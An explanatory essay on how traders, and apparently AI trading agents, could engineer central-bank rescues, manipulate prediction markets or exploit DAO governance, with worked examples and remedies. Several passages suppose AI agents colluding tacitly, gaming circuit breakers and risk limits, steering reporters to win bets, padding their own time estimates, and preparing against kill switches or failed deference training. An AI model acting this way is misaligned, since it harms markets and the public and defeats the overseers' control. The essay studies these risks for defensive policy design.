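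### How traders can engineer a rescue

Financial dominance occurs when a central bank has to cut interest rates, or give up a rise that the economy needs, because the financial system would otherwise break. Traders can bring it about by borrowing so much that any tightening would cause a crisis. In a related case, the central bank lends to troubled firms or buys their assets. Brunnermeier argues that traders can not only expect such help but also arrange their positions so that providing it is the central bank's best response, even if the firms are bankrupt and not just short of cash.

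He describes this trap without a formal model, but a small game with invented numbers shows how it could work. Ten traders each have 2 billion of their own money and borrow more to buy bonds. In a calm year their positions earn 5%. A shock comes one year in five, and the positions then lose 15%, or 10% if the central bank steps in. The average return is 1% without rescues and 2% with them. Trading and borrowing costs rise with the square of the combined positions, from 0.25 billion a year at 50 billion to 1 billion at 100 billion.

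If the central bank does nothing in a shock, the traders' forced selling causes damage equal to a tenth of their combined positions. A rescue prevents the damage but costs 12 billion in bad loans and higher inflation. The central bank therefore steps in only if combined positions are above 120 billion. Leverage in the table is the traders' positions divided by their own money, and the other amounts are in billions.

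| Combined positions | Leverage | Rescue in a shock? | Average profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 100 | 5 | No | 0 |
| 120 | 6 | No | −0.24 |
| 121 | 6.05 | Yes | 0.96 |
| 150 | 7.5 | Yes | 0.75 |

Without the prospect of a rescue, the traders would do best with positions of 50 billion. With that prospect, they build positions of just over 120 billion and earn almost four times as much. They stop there because further borrowing adds more to their costs than to their returns. The public pays for the extra earnings through rescues, which cost an average of 2.4 billion a year. With positions of 50 billion, a shock would do 5 billion of damage one year in five, or an average of 1 billion a year.

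The central bank could prevent this by promising never to rescue anyone, if the traders believed it. But when a shock arrives and positions stand at 121 billion, keeping the promise costs 12.1 billion, compared with 12 billion for a rescue, so the bank has a reason to break it. This commitment problem leads to moral hazard, in which the traders take risks whose losses fall partly on the public.

Nothing in the example requires AI, and bankers have had this incentive for as long as central banks have rescued them. AI would make the problem worse if it helped traders to locate the threshold or to reach it together. A trader can't profitably reach it alone. If nine traders hold 5 billion each, the tenth would need more than 75 billion to trigger a rescue, and its costs would leave it with an average loss of about 4 billion a year. But if the other nine already hold just over 12 billion each,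 the tenth earns about 0.10 billion by doing the same and 0.025 billion by going back to 5 billion. It is therefore stable for all ten to hold 5 billion or for all ten to hold just over 12 billion, much like the two outcomes of an attack on a currency peg.

In simulated markets, the trading programs of Dou and colleagues coordinated through prices. Programs that do this might shift from the safe pattern to the dangerous one without exchanging a message, but this is a conjecture because the simulations contained no central bank. The shift would also be hard to spot, because a supervisor who examined any one trader would find an ordinary position of 12 billion. Brunnermeier compares central bankers in this situation to the Go commentators, who recognised the purpose of the move only later.

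The traders in the table still lose money in a shock, so they have no reason to cause one. A generous rescue would change that. If the central bank cut interest rates deeply, raising the price of existing bonds enough for the traders to end a shock year with a gain of 8% instead of a loss of 10%, they would earn more from a shock than from a calm year. Brunnermeier's traders would then have the same motive as Hall's Flo. On positions of 121 billion, raising the chance of a shock by ten percentage points would be worth about 0.36 billion a year to the traders.

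Brunnermeier calls his policy proposals speculative. He expects the benefits of AI in finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, to outweigh the risks. He studies an extreme case so that central banks can prepare for it. This matters when judging his proposals, because several of them would impose burdens every day to guard against something that may never happen.

### Making a refusal believable

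His most important structural remedy is to separate markets, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast orders, most of which would come from AI. If trading on the fast venue breaks down, people can keep trading on the slow one. In the example, this reduces the damage if the central bank refused a rescue. If the damage halved, the threshold would rise from 120 to 240 billion. Traders would lose almost 1 billion a year at that size, so they would go back to 50 billion.

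If the second venue cut the damage by only a fifth, the threshold would rise to 150 billion. The traders would then borrow even more than before, because they could still earn 0.75 billion a year at that threshold, three times what they earn at 50 billion. In this example, the damage has to fall by about 36% before they give up on a rescue.

Separate venues also have fewer buyers and sellers each, which makes trading more expensive in normal times. The same bonds would trade on both venues, which is a harder problem. Traders with access to both would spread a fall in prices from one to the other within moments, and keeping those traders out would let the prices drift apart. The slow venue would also have to decide whom to admit, which would be difficult if, as Brunnermeier expects, many traders are "AI-centaurs", people who work together with AI.

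Strict, simple rules are a more direct remedy. Limiting every trader's leverage to 5 would cap combined positions at 100 billion, below the threshold. Brunnermeier prefers such limits to finely tuned ones because detailed rules give a program more to exploit. For example, a regulator may limit a fund's value-at-risk, here the loss it exceeds on only 1% of days. A contract that earns a small fee each day but has a 0.5% daily chance of an enormous loss does not raise that measure. A program told to maximise its return within the limit will tend to collect such contracts, even with no intention to deceive.

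A simple leverage limit treats safe and risky positions alike. A fund that holds short-term government bonds at a leverage of 8 may be safer than one that holds shares at a leverage of 4, but only the first would break the rule. Brunnermeier calls such a limit a retreat. Firms would also have a reason to fill their allowance with the riskiest assets, or to move their business to companies outside the regulator's authority.

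Central banks have traditionally tried to discourage reliance on rescues by staying vague about when they would provide one. Brunnermeier expects this vagueness to stop working, because AI can infer an unspoken rule from a central bank's past behaviour. The only remaining option would be for the central bank to announce a range of possible responses and choose among them at random. If a rescue followed only 40% of the shocks that would otherwise justify one, the traders in the example would earn slightly more by staying at 50 billion than by going past 120 billion.

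Randomisation works only if the central bank accepts the result of the draw. If the draw rules out a rescue when positions stand at 121 billion, the central bank has the same reason to break its word as before. Accepting the draw would also mean leaving the economy without help in some crises that no trader had engineered. Randomisation therefore needs an outside mechanism that makes the draw binding, and Brunnermeier does not supply one.

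He also considers bypassing the markets. A central bank that can direct credit to businesses, or trade government bonds of every maturity itself, has less to fear from the traders' collapse. These powers would weaken the traders' threat even if the bank seldom used them. But they would give the state a larger role in deciding who gets credit, and any fixed commitment by the central bank, such as a ceiling on bond yields, would give speculators a new target, as the sterling peg did in 1992.

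### Making coordination harder

Traders reach the threshold only if they act together, and Brunnermeier suggests several measures against collusion. One is a frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them all at one price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. Another is random clearing times, so that traders don't know exactly when an interval will end. A third is publishing less detailed data. He argues in one sentence that these changes would make it harder to tell who had broken a tacit agreement and would delay the punishment.

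Delay in noticing cheating can make an agreement much harder to sustain. In the earlier example of two traders who each buy three shares instead of four, the agreement holds if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If a trader needed three rounds to notice the other's cheating, the cheat would profit in all three, and the agreement would hold only if each valued the next round at least 79% as much as the present one.

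Random clearing times make it harder for traders to act at the same moment. Two speculators who plan to sell at the top of a bubble cannot be sure their orders will clear together, and if the orders fall into different auctions, the later seller gets a much worse price.

These measures also slow down honest traders, including those who need to hedge a risk quickly, and coarser data make prices harder for everyone to interpret. They would do nothing about the overcautious trading that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets, which doesn't depend on punishment. They also wouldn't stop traders from building up large positions over several months, which doesn't require speed, so batch auctions are probably a weak remedy for the rescue trap.

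Brunnermeier also suggests requiring firms to use different kinds of AI, because Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning programs coordinate more than language models do. He would consider liability for outcomes where collusion leaves no evidence of communication or intent. Such liability raises the same difficulties here as it does for a single manipulator.

### Controlling the agents

A regulator could require a person to authorise any trade above a certain size. The regulator could then hold that person responsible, but the size limit is hard to choose. An agent can make high-stakes trades alone if the limit is too high, while a limit that is too low leaves people approving hundreds of requests a day without reading them. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes.

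Brunnermeier adds that approval requires understanding. A manager who cannot follow the agent's reasons approves blindly, so the rule restores liability but not control. In the rescue example, even a careful manager who understood the trade would probably approve it, because each of the ten managers sees only a profitable position of 12 billion. The danger comes from the total, which only a regulator with data from all ten firms can see.

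Another approach is to change what the agent wants by giving it an incomplete reward function, so that it treats its stated goal as evidence about what people want rather than a complete statement of it. Brunnermeier draws on 2017 work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which shows why such an agent has a reason to accept oversight.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a trade is acceptable and worth 10, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and worth −20. Trading immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent first asks a person who would stop the harmful trade, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent certain that only profit matters would expect asking to cause delay and bring no benefit.

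This works only if the supervisor can recognise the harmful trades. If the supervisor approves everything, asking has a value of 1, the same as trading at once, so this remedy too is weaker when the agent understands the trades better than the supervisor does. An agent that has learned a central bank's preferences well enough to respect them has also learned when the bank will pay for a rescue. If its training in deference fails, it can use that knowledge to force one.

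Trading firms may not want such agents, since a rival's program designed only to maximize profit could earn more. Supervisors would therefore have to inspect the models that firms use. Brunnermeier's template is the system introduced in 2004 that lets banks calculate their own capital requirements with models that supervisors have vetted. But he also argues that banks game complex rules, an objection that applies to his template. He would go further and keep any AI model off the market until the supervisor had a more capable one, which would require AI companies to serve regulators before customers.

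### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In a 2024 speech, Hall called for every trading algorithm to have stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

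Brunnermeier agrees that circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, have helped contain flash crashes since exchanges began developing them after the 1987 crash. A pause gives people time to find out what happened and lets slower investors come in to buy. But he worries that AI traders would learn to exploit the rule. If trading stops when prices are down 7% and they are already down 6%, a holder who needs cash will sell at once to avoid getting trapped, which triggers the halt. An agent that anticipates this could sell a little earlier to trigger the halt itself, shut its rivals out of the market and buy back cheaply when trading resumes.

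He is more sceptical about a kill switch for all AI trading. An agent that had bought bonds but not yet sold futures against them would stop with the trade half done. Lenders would demand more collateral from firms with these unfinished hedges, and the firms would struggle to sell assets to raise it, because algorithms make most of the offers to buy.

This objection is weaker against Hall's proposal, which concerns one firm's program. If one of fifty similar market makers stops, the other forty-nine can take over its business. The objection does apply to the market-wide switch that Breeden mentioned, where the commitment problem returns. If stopping all AI trading would do 20 billion in damage and letting a crisis continue would do 15 billion, the regulator will not use the switch, and agents that can predict this will not be deterred by it. The switch is also better suited to faulty models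 than to profitable ones, because a program that has engineered a crisis for gain is working as designed and may have prepared for the shutdown.

Brunnermeier proposes combining the switch with separate fast and slow venues. If the regulator could move essential trading to the slow venue, a shutdown might cost 10 billion instead of 20, and the threat to use the switch would become believable. But the slow venue can take over only if enough people still know how to trade there, so it has to stay in regular use even when the fast one is cheaper. He would also keep kill switches, along with collateral set aside in advance, for withdrawing individual AI products that turn out to be harmful.

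## Bets and insurance that pay when something goes wrong

Traders who engineer a crash or a rescue profit through market prices, but a contract can also pay its holder when a named bad event happens. Insurance, credit default swaps and many prediction market contracts work this way. As with a short sale, the danger arises when the holder can cause the event and would otherwise lose little from it. The problem is much older than AI, and most remedies depend on knowing who holds the contract.

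### Insurance on a stranger's life

In eighteenth-century Britain, people insured the lives of strangers and collected when the strangers died. Parliament restricted the practice in the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, whose preamble calls it "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act forbids insurance on a life or any other event unless the person who benefits has what lawyers call an insurable interest, which means roughly that they stand to lose something if the event occurs. Section 3 limits the payout to the value of that interest.

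Suppose a merchant owes a creditor 500, and the creditor would lose all of it if the merchant died. With a policy for 500, the creditor gets 500 whether the merchant lives or dies, but with a policy for 2,000, the creditor would be 1,500 better off if the merchant died. The preamble mentions only gambling, but capping the payout at the amount owed also removes the creditor's profit from killing the merchant.

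Capping the cover at the 500 debt does not give the creditor a reason to keep the merchant alive. Cover of 400 would, because the creditor would still lose 100 if the merchant died. The cap also has to change with the debt. If the merchant repays the 500 and the policy continues, the creditor again gains from the merchant's death.

Insurers can enforce a cap only if they know who will get the money. Section 2 of the *Life Assurance Act, 1774*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, makes it unlawful to issue a policy that does not name the people who benefit.

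### A default arranged for a payout

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a borrower defaults, even if the buyer has lent that borrower nothing. Critics often compare this to buying fire insurance on a neighbour's house. Traders dismissed the comparison until December 2017, when GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, offered the US homebuilder Hovnanian cheap finance if it defaulted on a small part of its debt. Hovnanian agreed. According to the financial news service IFR, GSO stood to receive a large payout once the default occurred.

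Under the plan, as the law firm Kramer Levin explained it, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy and hold $26 million of the company's notes, and the terms of Hovnanian's new debt would bar it from paying $1.04 million of interest on them in May 2018. Hovnanian would owe that interest to its own subsidiary, so outside lenders would lose nothing if it missed the payment. The amount was just large enough to trigger the standard swap contract, which covered missed payments of at least $1 million. Kramer Levin noted that it was also small enough to avoid the clauses that let a company's other lenders treat one default as a default on their own loans.

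Suppose the swaps pay GSO 100 and the cheap loan to Hovnanian costs GSO 40 (these figures are invented). GSO gains 60, Hovnanian gains 40, and the firms that sold the swaps lose 100. GSO could not trigger the default itself, so it used the cheap loan to pay Hovnanian to do so.

A rule requiring an insurable interest might not have prevented this, because GSO would have had one as soon as it lent Hovnanian money. The planned default would trigger the swaps without harming the loan. A cap on cover works only if the event that triggers the payment also causes the loss.

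In January 2018 a federal judge denied a request by Solus, a fund on the losing side, to block GSO's plan. According to Macaskill's *CFTC intervention raises reputation risks over Hovnanian default*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, said that April that "manufactured credit events" might amount to market manipulation. Simon Firth, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, told IFR that frequent arranged defaults could destroy confidence in the whole swap market.

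Quinn Emanuel's *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019) describes contract amendments that the main trade group for credit default swaps proposed in March 2019. Such amendments have to distinguish a default that a company chooses from one it cannot avoid. One possible test is whether the missed payment reflects, or causes, a real decline in the company's finances. A missed payment to the company's own subsidiary would fail that test, so the swaps would pay nothing and nobody would have a reason to arrange the default.

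### The Pentagon's market in political events

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a project called the Policy Analysis Market, which ended before trading began because of the objection that a contract might reward the people who cause a disaster. Reason (2003) put the set-up cost at $8 million and the planned number of traders at 10,000. People would have traded contracts on the economic, civil and military future of eight Middle Eastern countries. A contract might have paid according to Syria's national output, for example. But Science News reported that the developers' website also invited suggestions for further topics and mentioned terrorist attacks and assassinations as possibilities.

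Critics called the Policy Analysis Market a terrorism futures market, and Senator Ron Wyden called it "grotesque". The Pentagon cancelled it on 29 July 2003, according to *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* by the economist Robin Hanson, who originated the market.

According to OODA Loop (2003), Hanson replied that ordinary intelligence work involves paying unsavoury people and killing possible enemies, and that a market involves neither. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the market was uniquely immoral, but it does not address whether a terrorist could profit. Hanson later studied the press coverage and concluded that better-informed journalists had favoured the market. According to Econlib (2005), daily news outlets had been scornful and slower publications kinder. Neither observation settles the question of incentives, because the market never opened.

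If each account could win at most $100, hardly anyone with only one account would plan an attack for the money. But someone who secretly controlled 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts could win up to $500,000 from the other half.

Even then, the price offers some protection. An attacker has to buy before the attack, and heavy buying raises the price, which is the kind of warning the Pentagon wanted. Spreading the purchases over many accounts does not prevent the rise, because the rise depends on the total bought. But analysts would still have to distinguish the attacker's purchases from those of traders who had read an alarming newspaper article.

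### Paying forecasters who can cause what they forecast

An organiser can also remove the incentive through the payment formula. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies forecasters who might act against the organiser. Its examples include terrorism and an employee who sabotages a product after predicting that the launch will fail. A mechanism is principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the organiser, whom the paper calls the principal.

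They work with proper scoring rules, which are formulas that pay a forecaster most, on average, for an honest probability. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a chance p of the bad event receives

2p − p² if the event happens, and 1 − p² if it does not.

If the forecaster believes the chance is q, the average payment is 1 − q + 2pq − p², which is highest when the reported chance p equals q. But the forecaster receives 2p − 1 more if the event happens than if it does not, so anyone who has reported a chance above ½ gains from the event.

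Paying an extra 1 when the event does not happen removes this gain. The difference becomes 2p − 2, which is never above zero. Because the extra payment does not depend on the report, reporting honestly still earns the highest average payment.

| Reported chance | Payment if the event happens | Payment if not | Payment if not, with the extra 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
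| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A smaller extra payment would not always be enough. If it were 0.5, a forecaster who had reported 0.8 would still gain 0.1 from the event.

The extra payment also deters forecasters from planning to cause the event before they report. Under the original rule, a forecaster who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects 0.91 from an honest report. If they can cause the event with certainty, they can get 1 by reporting 100% and then causing it. With the extra payment, the honest report pays an average of 1.81, while the sabotage still pays only 1.

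The drawback is the cost. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case cost the organiser about n times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary prediction market can be cheap because forecasters take turns and each is paid only for improving on the previous report. With a starting report of ½, the quadratic rule then costs the organiser at most 0.25, however many people take part. But a payment that stops one forecaster from causing the event doesn't stop the next, so every forecaster who could cause it needs a separate payment. If the organiser pays 100 people separately under the corrected rule, the extra payments total 100 when nothing happens, and with 10,000 people they total 10,000. Shrinking every payment would hold the total down but leave each forecaster with little reason to do research.

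This method therefore suits a small team better than a public market. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a worker who helps a manager to forecast how long a task will take and then decides how fast to work. If the pair are paid only for accuracy, they can forecast eight days for a six-day job and finish exactly on day eight. Bacon and colleagues identify the rules that reward honest forecasts and fast work together. One such rule, for tasks of up to ten days, pays each of them

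200 − 20t + 2tf − f²

where f is the forecast and t the actual time, both in days. Forecasting six days and taking six earns 116. Forecasting six and taking eight earns 100, and forecasting eight in order to take eight earns 104. A coding agent that quotes its own completion times would face the same choice.

A stake outside the market is sometimes enough to keep bets from changing how people behave, without any special payment. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who bet on the success of their own project. If hard work brings them a benefit or burden apart from the bets, within a certain range, they behave as they would have without the bets, but if it brings neither, they may slack off and report dishonestly. Employees usually have a salary and a reputation to consider, whereas a trading program has such a stake only if its deployer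 put one into its objective.

A forecaster can also influence events through advice. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that an adviser who earns more for accurate predictions has an incentive to push the decision-maker towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Making several advisers compete in a zero-sum contest, where one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive. If one agent secretly ran all the advisers, its total score would always be zero, so it would gain nothing by steering the decision or by forecasting honestly.

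### Prediction markets in 2025 and 2026

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to LexBlog. Kedrosky gives an example of AI trading on these markets in which programs profited from badly priced bets on what an official would say. An agent could also profit from such bets by influencing the official.

Suppose a contract pays 1 if the official says "recession", and an agent buys 10,000 of them at 0.20 each. It then emails reporters to suggest they ask about a recession, which raises the chance of the official saying the word from 20% to 30%. The emails cost almost nothing and add 1,000 to the agent's expected payout. An instruction to make money on prediction markets would not rule this out, and the agent would need no unusual abilities. But the claim that agents will do this is a forecast, and Kedrosky's example is not evidence for it.

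The concern about people is more immediate. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported in June that exchanges were racing to curb bets by people connected to the event. In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) distinguish bets that use confidential information from bets on events the trader can influence. For example, an officer who learns the date of an air strike and bets on it is using confidential information, while a minister who can order the strike can also influence the outcome.

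US law deals with these two cases differently. Levin and colleagues explain that trading on confidential information generally breaks the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, only if the trader obtains or uses the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An agent that bets on its own plan has not taken a secret from anyone, so a regulator would have to rely on rules against manipulation or on laws against the act itself. Suggesting a question to a reporter would ordinarily break no law.

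In *Don't mention the rules*, Haque (2026) argues that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can regulate these exchanges effectively. Levin and colleagues say some exchanges already have broader bans than the CFTC or prosecutors could enforce. By October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was also monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*). Insider trading in contracts on corporate earnings is close to the SEC's usual work, since a company's staff can both know and affect the figures.

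In 2011 the CFTC banned contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under state or federal law. It did not define these categories, and nearly every attempt to apply the ban led to a dispute, according to the law firm Cahill. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that replaces the blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). The five categories remain, and the CFTC can still block a contract if it finds, after a review of up to 90 days, that the contract is contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

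Much depends on when a contract "involves" one of these activities, which the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) set out to settle when it proposed the change in June. A contract on whether a president will leave office by a certain date would pay out after an assassination, even if its terms never mention one. A reviewer could ask how easily a single trader could bring about the event, since one person can kill a president but hardly any trader can move a large country's inflation rate.

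### Splitting a bet over many accounts

Most of these remedies assume that each trader has one account. Suppose causing an event costs an agent 5,000, including the expected penalty, and the exchange caps each account's winnings at 100. With one account the agent loses money, but with 51 it makes a profit. If each account costs 10 to open, the agent needs 56 to profit. The cap protects the exchange against any number of accounts only if each extra account costs at least as much as the agent can win with it.

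| Remedy | What happens when an agent uses many accounts |
|---|---|
| Insurable interest | Ten policies can each cover the same loss of 100 and pay 1,000 together, unless insurers compare names |
| Position limit | The limit fails if an extra account costs less than it can win |
| Banned subject | The ban holds on that exchange, but the agent can bet elsewhere |
| Contract terms that exclude arranged events | The terms hold, because no account receives a payout |
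| Extra payment when nothing happens | The agent still loses from the event, but it collects the extra payment on every account |
| Identity checks | The checks hold until the agent borrows other people's names |

Limits and insurable interest therefore both rely on identity checks. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the CFTC will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. Exchanges can then add up one person's positions across several accounts. To get round this, an agent could pay people to lend their names. With a limit of 50 per name, the agent in the example would need 101 accounts, and any of those 101 people might report the scheme.

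Position limits also make the market less informative. Di and colleagues note that limits may stop traders from revealing everything they know. If nobody can win more than 100, an expert with strong evidence can't move the price any further than someone who is guessing.

Identity checks work less well when copies of one agent work for different owners. If a thousand owners each run a copy with its own account, the exchange will correctly count a thousand traders. Each copy might hold a small position and send one email to a reporter, and no owner would have split a position across accounts. To notice the pattern, the exchange would have to record which model placed each order as well as who owned the account.

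Banning contracts on a subject does not require counting traders, so it is the more dependable remedy where one actor could easily cause the event. It works less well when other markets offer a similar bet. An agent that expects to profit from a war can buy oil futures instead of a war contract, and governments cannot ban oil futures without also taking them away from airlines that need protection against rising fuel prices.

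## The 2022 vote that emptied Beanstalk, and AI agents that attack blockchain contracts

Most blockchains don't check who their users are, so an agent can open as many accounts as it likes. Blockchain projects that hold votes therefore usually count coins instead of people. Extra accounts bring no extra votes, but anyone can buy or borrow votes. In April 2022 someone borrowed a large majority of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, used them to take its funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction.

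### A majority for one transaction

A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored on that record that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Exchanges and lending services run on smart contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that thefts from these contracts are often instant and irreversible.

Many of the groups that control such contracts are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Holders of a DAO's governance token vote on its spending and its code, usually with one vote per token, much as shareholders vote in a company (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*).

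A flash loan needs no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so if the borrower can't repay, the money never leaves the lender. This lets a lender make a billion-dollar loan to a stranger at almost no risk.

Beanstalk issued a coin that was meant to stay at one dollar. Its emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds vote to put a proposal into effect at once, provided the proposal had been submitted at least 24 hours earlier. The attacker submitted a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine, waited a day, and on 17 April took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. The attacker converted the loan into votes, passed the proposal, received the project's funds and repaid the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the attacker's share of the vote at over 78%.

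*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), the developers' statement, reports the theft of about $77 million in users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own coins. CertiK puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Most of the difference between the loss and the profit was probably the value of Beanstalk's own coins, which the attacker could not cash in once the project had collapsed. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the developers offered a $1.8 million bounty for the return of 90% of the money.

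The attacker neither gained nor lost from the collapse itself, because the voting power came from a flash loan and the attacker had no lasting stake in the coins. Anyone who had owned that share of the votes for years would have held a fortune in coins that the theft made worthless.

The 24-hour wait did not stop the attack because it applied to the proposal, not the votes. During that day the attacker needed only a small deposit of Beanstalk's coins, and the proposal looked to other users like a charitable donation.

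### Making voters keep a stake

A project can stop people from voting with flash-loaned tokens by fixing each account's voting weight at a set moment before voting starts. A flash loan begins and ends within one transaction, so the borrower doesn't hold the borrowed tokens at that moment. The Paypers quotes Beanstalk's project leads admitting they had no such protection.

In many DAOs, tokens count in a vote only if their holders have assigned the votes to someone, possibly themselves, before the voting weights are fixed. Several of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined fixed the weights one block after a proposal appeared, which on Ethereum is about 12 seconds. That stops an attacker from voting with tokens borrowed through a flash loan, but it leaves honest holders no time to assign their votes and oppose a theft. A longer gap would give them time but would also let the attacker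 buy more tokens.

Fixing voting weights early doesn't stop an attacker who can hold tokens for a day. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying the tokens of a DAO called Indexed Finance, proposed to take control of its funds, voted in favour and sold the tokens before voting ended. Other holders narrowly defeated the proposal.

A lock-up prevents that early sale by making voters leave their tokens in a contract for some time after the vote. Suppose an attacker needs tokens worth 100 to win a vote and can then take 40 in other currencies, after which the token loses 60% of its value. Borrowing money or tokens costs 10% a year, and a flash loan costs 0.1%. The table leaves out the price rise that buying so many tokens would cause.

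| What the attacker does | Cost of borrowing | Loss on tokens | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a flash loan, with no safeguard in place | 0.1 | 0 | 39.9 |
| Borrows money, buys tokens, sells them after a day | 0.03 | 0 | 39.97 |
| Borrows money, buys tokens, must keep them for 30 days | 0.8 | 60 | −20.8 |
| Borrows tokens, must keep them for 30 days | 0.8 | 0 | 39.2 |

The lock-up rules out the flash loan and turns the buyer's gain of 40 into a loss of about 21. The buyer loses because they still own the tokens when the price falls. The interest adds little to the loss.

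An attacker who borrows tokens, rather than money to buy them, avoids this loss, as Feichtinger and colleagues note, because they only have to return the tokens. The lender gets back tokens worth 40 instead of 100. A lock-up therefore protects a DAO only if few people will lend out its tokens for that long. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes giving more weight to votes from people who have held their tokens for longer. If weight built up evenly over a year, an attacker who had held tokens for a month would need twelve times as many to have the same voting power as someone with full weight. New members would also have little say, however much they had invested.

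A lock-up also fails if there is too much to steal. In the example, the buyer loses money only if the token falls by more than about 40%. In March 2024 the DAO Ampleforth held assets, apart from its own token, worth about five times as much as all the votes that holders had assigned. Someone who bought a majority could have lost the full value of the tokens and still made a large profit. But it would have been hard to buy enough tokens, since the two exchange versions that Feichtinger and colleagues checked had only about 9% of the number needed. A limit on how much one proposal can spend is a more reliable safeguard. With a limit of 5, the buyer in the table would lose money if the token fell by more than about 4%.

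Curve and Maker, which both require lock-ups, had the highest turnout of the 26 DAOs, at 47% and 15% of all tokens, compared with an average of about 5%. A project can therefore require a lock-up and still have active voters, although lock-ups might be expected to discourage voting because holders can't sell in a crisis. Two projects are too few to show that lock-ups raise turnout.

Lock-ups deter people who would destroy a project more than people who would exploit it while it keeps running. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes a large holder of locked tokens at the exchange Balancer, known as Humpy. Although Humpy had a stake in Balancer's survival, Humpy exploited it for profit through what the paper calls a money-printing pool, until other voters shut the pool down.

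### Delays and deposits

A delay between the vote and its execution gives other people time to withdraw their money or stop the payment, but it doesn't change what the voters stand to lose. The delay helps only if someone is watching. In 2023 an attacker put more than 20 meaningless proposals to the inactive DAO Synthetify over two months, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition. An AI agent could easily read every proposal and warn the holders, though an attacker's agent could just as easily search for DAOs that nobody watches. Delays also slow urgent repairs, which is presumably why Beanstalk had an emergency procedure.

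A project can instead demand a deposit from anyone who makes a proposal and keep it if the proposal is a theft. If an attacker expects to take 40 and to forfeit the deposit half the time, the deposit must exceed 80 to make the attack unprofitable. An honest proposer who ties up 80 for a month at 10% a year gives up about 0.7, which is a lot to pay for suggesting a small change. A separate body that the attacker can't outvote also has to decide what counts as theft, because if token holders decide, an attacker with a majority can vote to get the deposit back.

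### When the ruin of a currency pays

Lock-ups assume that a voter loses money when the token falls, but an attacker can reverse that with a short sale. *SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025) gives the profit, before the cost of the attack, as

(price before − price after) × (coins sold short − coins held)

Suppose controlling a currency takes 100 million coins, and an attack cuts the price from $1 to $0.40. An attacker who holds those coins and has also sold 200 million borrowed coins gains $60 million. With 100 million borrowed coins sold, the attacker breaks even, and with 50 million, the attacker loses $30 million. To profit, the attacker therefore has to sell more borrowed coins than the controlling stake, and someone has to lend that many.

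In 2013 the computer scientists Joshua Kroll, Ian Davey and Edward Felten described an attacker who destroys a cryptocurrency for a gain outside it. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to ruin the US gold reserve so that his own gold rises in value. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) contrasts this motive with that of attackers who seek a gain inside the system. A thief who spends the same coins twice, for example, wants them to keep their value.

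Someone could attack Bitcoin this way without buying any coins, because control depends on computing power. Operators called miners run computers that add new payments to the record, and they earn bitcoin for it. Whoever controls most of the computing power can reverse recent payments or block new ones.

An attacker who mines also earns these rewards, which offset the cost of the attack. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023) shows that the net cost depends on the difference between the miner's profits with and without the attack, and that it can be zero or negative. Suppose the computers cost 100 to run during the attack, and the rewards are worth 100 at the old price. If the price holds, the rewards cover the running costs. If the attack halves the price, they are worth only 50, and the short position has to earn more than 50 for the attacker to profit.

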